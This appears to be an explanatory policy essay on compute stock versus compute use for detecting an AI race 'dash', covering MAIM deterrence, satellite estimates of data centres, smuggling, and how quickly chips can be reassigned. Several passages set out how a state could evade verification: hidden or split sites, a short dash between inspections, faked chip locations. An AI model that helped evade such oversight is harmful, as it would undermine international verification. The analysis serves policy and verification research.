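# Counting a rival's AI computing power versus detecting a change in how it is used

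## What is the difference between how much AI computing a rival has and what it does with it?

In writing about AI policy, compute means the processing power available for building and running AI systems. It comes from specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. Large numbers of these chips are expensive, fill whole buildings and draw a lot of electricity, so a government can learn a fair amount about how many a rival owns. It is much harder to learn what the chips are doing on a given day. This matters because a state could make a sudden push toward far more powerful AI with chips it already has, and an observer who watched only for new chips would not notice.

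### Chips, clusters and what runs on them

Operators usually mount several AI chips in a server and wire many servers together into a cluster, so that the chips can share one job. A data centre is the facility that houses the hardware, and it can hold several clusters. A leading-edge server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack-sized system more than $3 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call compute use "large-scale" when it amounts to what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. By early 2025, the leading projects were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips.

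Developers use AI chips for training, inference and experiments. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights. It usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. Experiments are often small training runs that test an idea before developers use a large cluster for it.

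These categories overlap. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. A company can also run inference for its own research, with thousands of copies of a model writing code and designing experiments to help its researchers build the next model. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers with little or no human help. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that their companies will fully automate this work by 2028. A description of what a cluster is doing therefore needs to include both the kind of computation and the person or project it serves.

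### Stock, use and capability

An observer may want to know a rival's compute stock, compute use or capability. *Compute stock* is the AI chips a country or company has installed, with the power and buildings to run them. *Compute use* is what those chips are running at a given time, and for whom. *Capability* is what the resulting AI systems can do. People often infer use from stock and capability from use, but both inferences are weak.

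A rival's stock of chips limits how much computation it can do in a given period, but the rival can divide that computation in many ways among pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving paying customers. Companies guard this split closely. IFP found that US federal and state law requires hardly any public disclosure of it, so Americans cannot look it up even for American companies.

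Inferring capability from use is no safer. Two developers can use the same amount of computation and end up with models of very different quality, depending on their methods and data. Testing a rival's public products helps only in part because, as Baker and colleagues point out, such tests miss systems the rival never releases, and a dishonest operator might recognise the tester and adjust the answers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, regard present assessments of capability as imprecise and often wrong, even for models that everyone can access. They write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and expect rival governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Chips may still be fairly easy to count, but a chip count measures an input to the threat, while a missile count comes close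 to measuring the threat itself.

### A dash without construction

A *dash* is a rapid, concentrated effort to reach a decisive AI capability before rivals can respond. A state might attempt one by building computing facilities very quickly, and observers could detect the construction. It could also take either of two other routes that require no construction.

A rival state, or a company under its direction, can move installed chips from serving customers to training, experiments or automated AI research. Its researchers can also find better algorithms, so that the same computation produces a stronger model. Analysts measure both changes in *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

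In a hypothetical example, a company uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips to serve customers and the other 40,000 for research and training. It then moves 50,000 chips from serving customers to research and training, which now have 90,000, or 2.25 times as many as before. Its researchers also find a method that halves the computation needed for a given result. Together, these changes give the company 4.5 times as much effective compute for developing new models, but an inspector would count 100,000 chips both before and after.

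The two routes can also reinforce each other, since an operator may find better algorithms by shifting chips to automated AI research.

### Why deterrence depends on seeing use

The best-known plan for stopping a dash is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that no great power would accept a rival building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, because sole possession could let the rival dominate everyone else. The threatened state would sabotage the project first, through cyberattacks or, if necessary, missile strikes on data centres. A government that expects this has reason not to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine, but under MAIM a state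 has to act before its rival finishes, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, where they describe the scheme as pre-emption.

So the threat is of little use unless the state making it notices the dash while it is still going on. The clearest red line that Hendrycks and Khoja offer is a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. Because this line concerns how computing power is used, nobody can tell whether a rival has crossed it by counting chips.

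In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies on tracking a "big three" of chips, compute and data centres, and that milestones in these may be poor proxies for progress toward superintelligence. New algorithms, new architectures (the internal designs of models) and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. He describes two hypothetical errors. In the first, a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes from the stockpile that China is pulling ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington sets its sabotage plans in motion and may provoke retaliation. In the second, a missed alarm, American agencies fail to detect a powerful new architecture that raises China's AI capability without any change in its stock of computing power,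 and nobody responds until China has superintelligence.

Arnold's real-world example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with considerably less money and infrastructure than American companies were spending on their leading models, and credited this partly to advances in algorithm design. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. This is decent evidence that observers can misjudge what a rival can achieve with a given stock of chips. It is weaker evidence against counting chips, because R1 gave nobody a decisive lead, and Baker and colleagues, writing six months later with R1 in mind, still held that developing frontier models takes thousands of specialised chips. A chip count remains a useful guide to who could attempt a dash, but it can't show whether one has begun.

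In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney find that most of the conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable are missing or doubtful for AI. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a state might hide AI development by putting its data centres underground or spreading the work over many sites. Rivals would then be unsure even how much computing power it had. If the work were done in the open, a rival might still be unable to judge how dangerous the system was. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that there is a clear line to defend, because a country can advance in small steps, none of which looks like a provocation.

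Delaney's later reassessment, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, applies the slicing argument to hardware. A country could enlarge its installed compute and its training runs so gradually that no single step would prompt anyone to intervene. Delaney is less worried about surprise, because he expects AI-driven acceleration to be slow enough, at least in its early stages, for a rival to notice. A large algorithmic breakthrough could still surprise the rival, but he thinks this would depart from the fairly steady progress so far.

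Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence. They say states that cannot see what their rivals are doing will be tempted to strike early, and may strike by mistake, whether or not they have adopted a doctrine called MAIM. In their view, MAIM adds remedies, including talks to clarify red lines, agreed steps of escalation, and transparency and verification measures such as checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They think states are unlikely to rush into verification without a strong reason, and that a deterrence regime would give them one.

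The first part of this reply seems right. The false alarm Arnold describes could start a crisis between two governments even if neither had heard of MAIM. The second part depends largely on methods that still have to be developed. Checking where chips are helps states estimate how much computing power a rival has, but only something like the inspections would show how it is used. IFP wrote in August 2026 that no AI verification technology was yet mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side. Until that changes, states will rely mostly on espionage, which carries its own risks of escalation.

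### The warning margin

Seeing the dash is only part of the problem, because the observer also needs time to do something about it. The *warning margin* is the time left in a dash once rivals have received a signal, confirmed it and responded:

**warning margin = length of dash − (time to first signal + time to confirm + time to respond)**

Time is measured from the start of the dash. The first signal is the earliest observation that something has changed. Confirming means ruling out innocent explanations, such as Arnold's cloud computing project. Responding includes deciding and acting, up to the moment the action takes effect.

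Suppose a dash takes 90 days. If the first signal arrives after 30 days, confirmation takes another 21 and the response takes 14, the rivals have used 65 days and have a margin of 25. If the dash takes only 14 days and the other three figures stay the same, there is no margin, because the response is completed 51 days after the dash ends. Even the first signal arrives 16 days too late.

These numbers are illustrative, and the length of a dash is disputed (Hendrycks and Khoja speak of months to years, one critic of days to weeks). In the 90-day case, better sensors that moved the first signal from day 30 to day 10 would raise the margin from 25 days to 45. In the 14-day case, better sensors would not be enough, because confirming the signal and responding would take 35 days even if the signal were instant. Only governments that had decided beforehand what evidence they would accept and how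 they would respond could hope to act in time.

An observer who only counts chips is worse off than in either example. If the dash runs entirely on installed chips, the count never changes, so the observer never gets a first signal, however long the dash lasts.

A state might also be tempted to skip confirmation, which would save 21 days but lead it to act on false alarms. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues, in a related objection to MAIM, that the critical moment in a rival's development would be so hard to recognise that each side would scrutinise the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the balance could be highly unstable.

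### Known data centres and hidden ones

Baker and colleagues' verification scheme, which checks that the parties to an agreement are following its rules, covers both stock and use. Operators declare their large clusters and what they run on them. An inspector then has to establish that the declarations are true, that the declared activities are allowed, and that nothing is missing. Checking that nothing is missing takes two investigations. One accounts for all the large-scale computing at known data centres, which is a question about use. The other looks for hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, which is a question about stock.

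They build the scheme around chips because the alternatives are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, while algorithms and data take up very little space. But they warn of a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining what it does. Inspectors would need to do well at both finding hidden sites and checking how known ones are used, because a state that meant to cheat would pick whichever route carried the lower risk of detection. A near-perfect search for hidden sites would therefore push the cheating into known ones. The state could also split its cheating, with some unaccounted-for computing at a declared site and some at a secret one.

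A short dash would still count as large-scale use under Baker and colleagues' definition. A cluster of 100,000 chips does 1.4 million chip-days of work in 14 days, about three times what 5,000 chips do in 90 days. But they have the inspector verify compliance periodically, at a chosen frequency, and if that were once a quarter, a 14-day dash could begin and end between two visits.

All this assumes an agreement under which operators declare something. Without one, intelligence agencies have to find out on their own both how much compute a rival has and how it is used. IFP recommends that American agencies prioritize learning where foreign competitors keep large quantities of compute and how they use it. It lists intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared imagery, and chip supply-chain records as ways to do this. Supply-chain records and most satellite imagery help show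 where the chips are and how many there are, so agencies have to rely on intercepts and human sources for much of what they learn about how the chips are used.

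## What do satellites and chip counts reveal?

Satellite images show the equipment that powers and cools AI chips, but not the chips themselves, which are indoors. An analyst can use that equipment to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could draw, and then how many chips that electricity could run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the fullest public account of the calculation. Epoch AI is a research group that compiles a database of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements.

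### From a rooftop to a number of chips

The analyst first has to find the site, usually through news reports or company announcements, and confirm it is a data centre. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. A data centre usually has cooling units with visible fans, on the roof or beside the walls, and rows of box-shaped backup generators without fans. An electrical substation is normally nearby too, although in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building.

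Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a building's cooling capacity indicates roughly how much power its computers can draw. Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found it could predict a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. It counted seven cooling towers on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit document implies about 212 MW.

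The analyst then calculates the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment itself:

**IT power = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. IT power in turn gives the number of chips:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × equipment overhead)**

Here the overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that AI chips need around them. Epoch often sets it at a factor of 1.74. A building with 100 MW of IT power would therefore hold about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each.

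This calculation requires knowing the type of chip. If the owner hasn't disclosed it, Epoch looks at which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. To compare sites with different hardware, Epoch then converts the total into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak performance.

### How far off the estimates can be

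In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images would be of limited use because it is hard to work out from them how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they use. Epoch has since estimated power more accurately than that argument suggests, using a model based on cooling equipment. The model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because a cooling unit's real capacity depends on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of it.

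But Epoch had tuned the model partly on those same figures, so that range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. According to a further analysis, which is a better guide, an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the 57,000-chip building, that means 41,000 to 80,000 chips, before allowing for any mistake about the type of chip.

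The Federation of American Scientists report gives a wider range for Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch's calculations in the report range from roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Other evidence can narrow such a range. The local utility had published that one of the site's substations had a capacity of 150 MW, and the report's author inferred that another of about the same size would supply a further 150 MW. The utility's later announcement was consistent with this inference.

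Some mistakes are much larger. Epoch's model once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for its size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. An owner who wanted to mislead analysts might exploit either weakness. Epoch has mostly tested its method on American companies with no strong reason to disguise their roofs, so its error ranges may be too narrow for a government that has a strong reason to do so.

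Satellite images are more reliable for tracking construction. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows the foundations still unfinished. The steelwork was only nearing completion around August.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied Epoch's method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they are unlikely to house powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, Cottier and Bye found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment and a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW. Moving fans and water vapour,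 among other clues, suggested that three of the four were running.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the operating figure lower, at 170 MW, because one building had not yet opened and operators in the area reportedly fill only about 76% of their racks.

Cottier and Bye worked out the likely chips from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check against Huawei's total sales, they calculated that Horinger would have taken about 11% of all 910C chips sold, which they consider plausible.

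SpaceX's Colossus 2, also in the Memphis area, is the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives it about 1.11 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power. Horinger has roughly 7% of that computing capacity. Even if Horinger were at the top of its estimated range, Colossus 2 would be about eight times larger.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity but less than six times its power, because Nvidia's chips do more computation per watt than Huawei's. Power can also be a poor guide to computing capacity when comparing American sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at 1,037 MW, but Epoch AI puts its computing capacity at only 818,000 H100e.

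A wrong guess about the chips could therefore matter more than miscounting a fan. If Horinger's 170 MW powered chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the site would have about 200,000 H100e, well above the top of Cottier and Bye's range, even though the roofs would look the same.

The Horinger campus grew from about 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026, as one building after another opened. Its buildings have taken about two years on average to go from the start of the outer shell to nearly full operation. A state that tried to dash by putting up new buildings at that pace would give anyone watching many months of warning.

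### A ceiling, and what fits under it

The ceiling that a stock of chips puts on a rival's computation is simple to calculate:

**total operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

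100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

With perfect utilisation the total would be nearly 8 × 10²⁶, the most those chips could do in that time under any schedule. Most sites run well below their limits. Epoch AI estimated that the data centres in its database drew 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

The same calculation also works for real sites. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit number format that Epoch uses for its comparisons. At 40% utilisation, Horinger could do about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and Colossus 2 could do as many in under a week. A government that knows roughly how much computation a dangerous training run needs can therefore work out which rivals could attempt one and the minimum time they would need. This is also why some proposals would cap the stock of computing power itself.

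But at the same utilisation, the 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the example could be any of these:

- one training run for a single very large model
- 3,000 experiments of 10²³ operations each
- about 1.5 quadrillion tokens (fragments of words) from a finished model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token

The tokens could be answers to customers or automated AI research.

The type of chip also does not show whether it is used for training or inference. According to Huawei's own documents, the servers at Horinger are designed mainly for large-model training and inference. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans for training. Analysts may be able to check the number of chips once the site is finished, but the stated purpose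 comes from people familiar with DeepSeek's plans, and the company could change it.

It can be hard even to tell who is using a site. SpaceX's AI business owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch sometimes cannot find out who is using a data centre, or how much of it they use, even when it has a good estimate of the hardware.

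### Chips that nobody has counted

An upper limit on a rival's computing power is only as reliable as the count it is based on. On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is not secret, but Epoch has concentrated on large sites, mostly in the United States, and has not yet researched many others.

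Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total and roughly eight times what Horinger has. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end is fairly well supported, but the upper end depends on how much smuggling went undetected. Some of these chips may be in data centres that analysts have already photographed rather than in secret buildings, but an estimate based on the owner's known purchases would miss them.

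Secret data centres are also possible, and sources disagree somewhat about how easy they would be to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers a large site needs are hard to hide. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that analysts may not be able to identify even a very large data centre without knowing where to look, because the buildings can look too generic, and that smaller ones can occupy existing commercial or industrial premises.

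The small sites matter because ten 90 MW sites, with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, would together have almost as much computing capacity as Colossus 2. Distributed training, in which separate data centres work on the same model, is making it more practical to use such sites as one.

For these reasons, following chips through the supply chain looks more promising than searching for hidden buildings. An inspector who knows where the chips went does not need to identify every building, and chips are more closely tied to AI than buildings are. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to verify computing power, which are controlling the movement of hardware and modifying its design. A modified chip could, for example, report its approximate location and sign the report with a secret key. The scheme depends on protecting that key, because an owner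 who extracted it could fake the location. Tracking also does little to find chips that have already disappeared, unless inspectors can reconstruct old sales.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tries to estimate how much such a system would miss. It lays out a detailed scenario, meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the agreement, inspectors would track 98.5% of chips at audited sites, according to ASCII's *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

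In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, when the world has about 200 million and roughly half of those are doing AI research and development. Even if the cheating state had prepared its chip diversion competently, the project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The scenario gives such a project around a 10% chance of secretly reaching AI better than top human experts before 2040. It gives a much higher chance, about 50%, that the agreement will collapse or be seriously weakened.

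These figures come from the paper's own model, in which computing power is a key driver of progress. They allow for better algorithms leaking to the covert project, and the plan relies more on added computing power than on new algorithms, partly to limit such leaks. The project is also weak only by the standards of 2029. Its 500,000 H100e would be nearly half the computing power of Colossus 2 today, and less than Epoch's median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

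## How fast could existing data centres be switched to a dash?

An operator could probably move most of its chips from serving customers to research within days, and some within an hour. How much that would help a dash depends on how many chips were already doing research.

### How developers divide their compute now

Some of the best evidence comes from companies preparing to sell shares to the public, because they must publish their accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts on October 26, 2026, in an S-1, the registration document that American regulators require. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most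 of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the money went to research and development, and that serving customers accounted for an estimated share of less than a third.

A week later Anthropic amended the document to add the third quarter. The compute bill for those three months was $9.9 billion, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That is more than the company spent in the first half, so the split could easily have changed since June.

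Research spending covers both the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, and earlier work such as running experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final runs' share for three companies that had disclosed enough information. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese, and 9.6% at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is for 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on research compute, and is now mostly of historical interest. MiniMax's share would be about 12% without an uncertain estimate for one family of video models.

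These figures are shares of spending. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of computation, because chips assigned to them often sit idle between runs or while engineers find out why a job failed. An operator in a hurry could therefore get more computation from its research chips before taking any chips from customers.

### What a switch would gain

The gain is a simple ratio:

**gain in research compute = research share after the switch ÷ research share before it**

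The company in the earlier example moved 50,000 of its 100,000 chips to research. That raised research's share from 40% to 90%, a 2.25-fold increase, and left 10,000 chips for customers.

Getting the same gain from construction takes much longer. AI compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the time needed to grow 2.25 times is:

12 months × ln 2.25 ÷ ln 2.6 ≈ 10 months

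A leading developer's computing power can grow faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 384,000 H100e to 1.74 million during 2025, and at that pace the same gain would take six to seven months.

The result depends heavily on the starting share:

| Research share before the switch | Gain from moving to 90% | Building time for the same gain, at 2.6 times a year |
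|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 times | 14 months |
| 40% | 2.25 times | 10 months |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 7 months |
| 67% | 1.35 times | 4 months |

Anthropic seems to be near the bottom of this table. If everything it did not spend on customers in early 2026 went to research, its research share was already above two thirds, and dropping all its customers would have raised its research compute by less than half. The figure of 2.25 times is too high for a company like that.

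A government could gain more, because it could also take chips from outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half. Suppose a country's leading developers use 45% of its AI chips and devote two thirds of those to frontier research. That research then uses 30% of the country's chips, and a government that raised the share to 90% would triple the computing power available for it. This would take computing power from advertising systems, start-ups and most of the other businesses that use AI, which would be hard to do quietly.

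A developer could also concentrate the research chips it already has on one training run, without taking any chips away from serving customers. If final training runs normally get a tenth of research compute, then a developer with 40,000 research chips uses the equivalent of 4,000 for final runs, averaged over a year. Putting 20,000 on a single run would be five times as many. An observer who knew the exact split between customers and research would see no change, because the split would stay the same. If the company also switched more chips to research, for a total of 90,000, and gave half of that total to the run, the run would have 45,000 chips, or about 11 times the usual amount.

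These multiples somewhat overstate the advantage. Developers use so much computing power on experiments to learn which methods work at scale, and a team that skipped the experiments might waste its one large run.

### What operators would have to do

No developer is known to have published how long it took to switch a whole fleet, so most of the switching times here are estimates based on how the equipment works.

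The operator first stops sending customers' requests to the chips it wants. Engineers can do this within minutes by setting the load balancer, the software that distributes requests among servers, to skip those servers. The servers then finish the work they have, which takes seconds or minutes for a chatbot answer but may take hours for an AI agent on a long assignment, unless the operator cuts it off. Serving the remaining customers is harder. In the 2.25-times example, a sixth of the original serving chips would have to handle all of them, so the operator would have to refuse requests, slow its answers or give people a smaller model, and customers would notice.

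Next, a scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, gives the freed chips to research. Changing its priorities also takes minutes, if work is waiting.

The chips then need the right model and data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A server that reads 10 gigabytes a second loads it in 100 seconds. If thousands of servers load it at once, they may overwhelm the storage system, and loading could take hours. Training text is also only a small obstacle. Twenty trillion tokens at about four bytes each come to 80 terabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabits a second can copy to another site in under two hours.

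The slowest step is getting tens of thousands of chips to work on one training run. The chips exchange results constantly, so one bad cable or slow chip can hold up thousands of others. A fault matters less when a finished model is answering customers, because each copy can run on a single server or rack. Engineers would need days, perhaps a couple of weeks, to test the cluster and replace faulty parts. If the building lacks fast links between racks, installing them could take weeks or months. Nvidia said in 2024 that training on xAI's original Colossus cluster began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived. A cluster that is already running, with suitable links in place, should need less time, although xAI was working unusually fast.

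There is better evidence that operators can make smaller switches quickly. In an early 2025 account of its serving system, DeepSeek said it used its machines to serve customers at busy times and moved some of them to research and training at night. Those machines were needed for customers again the next day, so each move can only have taken a small part of a night.

OpenAI moved chips in the opposite direction, from research to serving users, in March 2025, when a craze for images in the style of Studio Ghibli films brought ChatGPT a million new users in one hour. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, an investor's newsletter article, reports that OpenAI borrowed computing capacity from its research division and delayed new features. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had been "forced to do a lot of unnatural things". The borrowing must have been quick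 to be useful, since 100 million people signed up within a week.

Lennart Heim has wondered whether companies run experiments at night, when fewer people use their products. A commenter on the newsletter ChinaTalk replied that the top laboratories do not shift chips so easily between research and inference, because each research team gets a fixed budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips busy nearly all the time. That may well describe an ordinary week at an American company. But managers set those budgets and could reverse them in an afternoon, and a long queue would help a dash because the freed chips could start on the waiting experiments at once.

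Whole sites have switched users too. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, changed its business model to rent capacity to outside companies, including Google. The switch to Anthropic would not have changed a count of the chips at the Memphis site.

### Three kinds of work a dash might run

A state in a hurry might want one very large model. The largest training run publicly known when Epoch AI compiled its list of key findings was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation in the 8-bit format, a run of that size would take about 180 days on 40,000 H100 chips and about 80 days on 90,000. The switch would save around 100 days, far more than the week or two of setup. Runs this large also need the most chips in one place, or in a few places with very good connections.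 The computing capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, so more sites can now host a run like this.

The actual duration could be longer, because 40% of peak speed is optimistic for modern training. Denain and Wu assumed that developers achieve 15% to 35% in pre-training, and much less in reinforcement learning, because much of it is inference.

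Alternatively, the state might use its chips for thousands of small experiments to look for a better method. Each one needs far fewer chips, so the operator can spread them across ordinary clusters and start them within hours. They would also be hard to recognise as a dash, because experiments already seem to take up the largest part of research compute at leading developers, and twice as many would look like a busy month of ordinary research.

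Automated AI researchers would be even quicker to start. Their work is nearly all inference, and if they are copies of the model that customers use, that model is already in the chips' memory. The operator would then only have to change whose requests the servers answer, which could take minutes.

The number of such researchers could be very large. Suppose the 50,000 chips in the example are H100s running at 10% of peak speed, which is lower than in training because inference uses chips less efficiently. Together they do about 10¹⁹ operations a second. A model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token would produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for 500,000 agents writing 100 tokens a second each. This calculation doesn't show whether the agents would be good researchers, and they would need other chips to run their experiments. A real dash would probably run experiments on some clusters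 and agents on the rest.

An observer looking only for training would see the experiments and miss the agents. This already matters because AI companies increasingly use their models for their own research. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Anthropic warned in its amended S-1 that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About a week later, Anthropic said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

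The chips are also getting better at running AI agents. While compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold. A count in H100e, which compares only peak speeds, would therefore have understated growth in the number of automated researchers the world's chips could run by a factor of nearly 1.8.

### What would slow a switch, and how a state could override it

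A company acting alone would have strong reasons not to drop its customers. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. Giving up all of it for a 90-day dash would cost more than $16 billion. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that each megawatt Anthropic uses for inference now brings in more than $60 million a year, up from about $16 million in 2025, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. At that rate, moving a single 100 MW building from inference to research for 90 days would cost about $1.5 billion in sales.

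The company would still have to pay for the chips. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, reckons that the company needs to increase its annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. Three months of bad service could permanently drive many customers to competitors, which might bankrupt a company that had counted on their money.

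A government could afford $16 billion, though, which is less than a tenth of what the United States spends on its armed forces in three months. A state could promise to cover the lost sales and the bills for the chips, and a company that believed the promise would have much less reason to resist. The state could also reduce the cost by taking chips first from free users and low-paying customers, although this would free fewer chips.

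Contracts can stop a developer from switching some of its chips to a dash. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services, and Epoch AI points out that a developer may lack operational control over the chips behind such services and be unable to reassign them to research. These chips made up only about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025, so this would not delay a dash for long.

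Other contracts make it easier to change who uses a chip. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was for capacity under short-term commitments, and that its agreements with SpaceX carry 90-day notice. An owner could take such chips back for its own dash within about three months without breaking any agreement. That is slower than rescheduling jobs inside one company, but faster than building a data centre at the pace seen at Horinger.

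The hardware can limit a switch to a dash. 许 reports that Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and chooses among them by task. Each type needs its own software, and combining types in one training run is difficult, so the largest run would probably have to fit on the largest group of one type. Chips that suit inference better than training, or that are in buildings with weak links between racks, would add little to such a run. These limits would do little to stop a dash based on automated researchers, because the operator could use the serving chips as they are.

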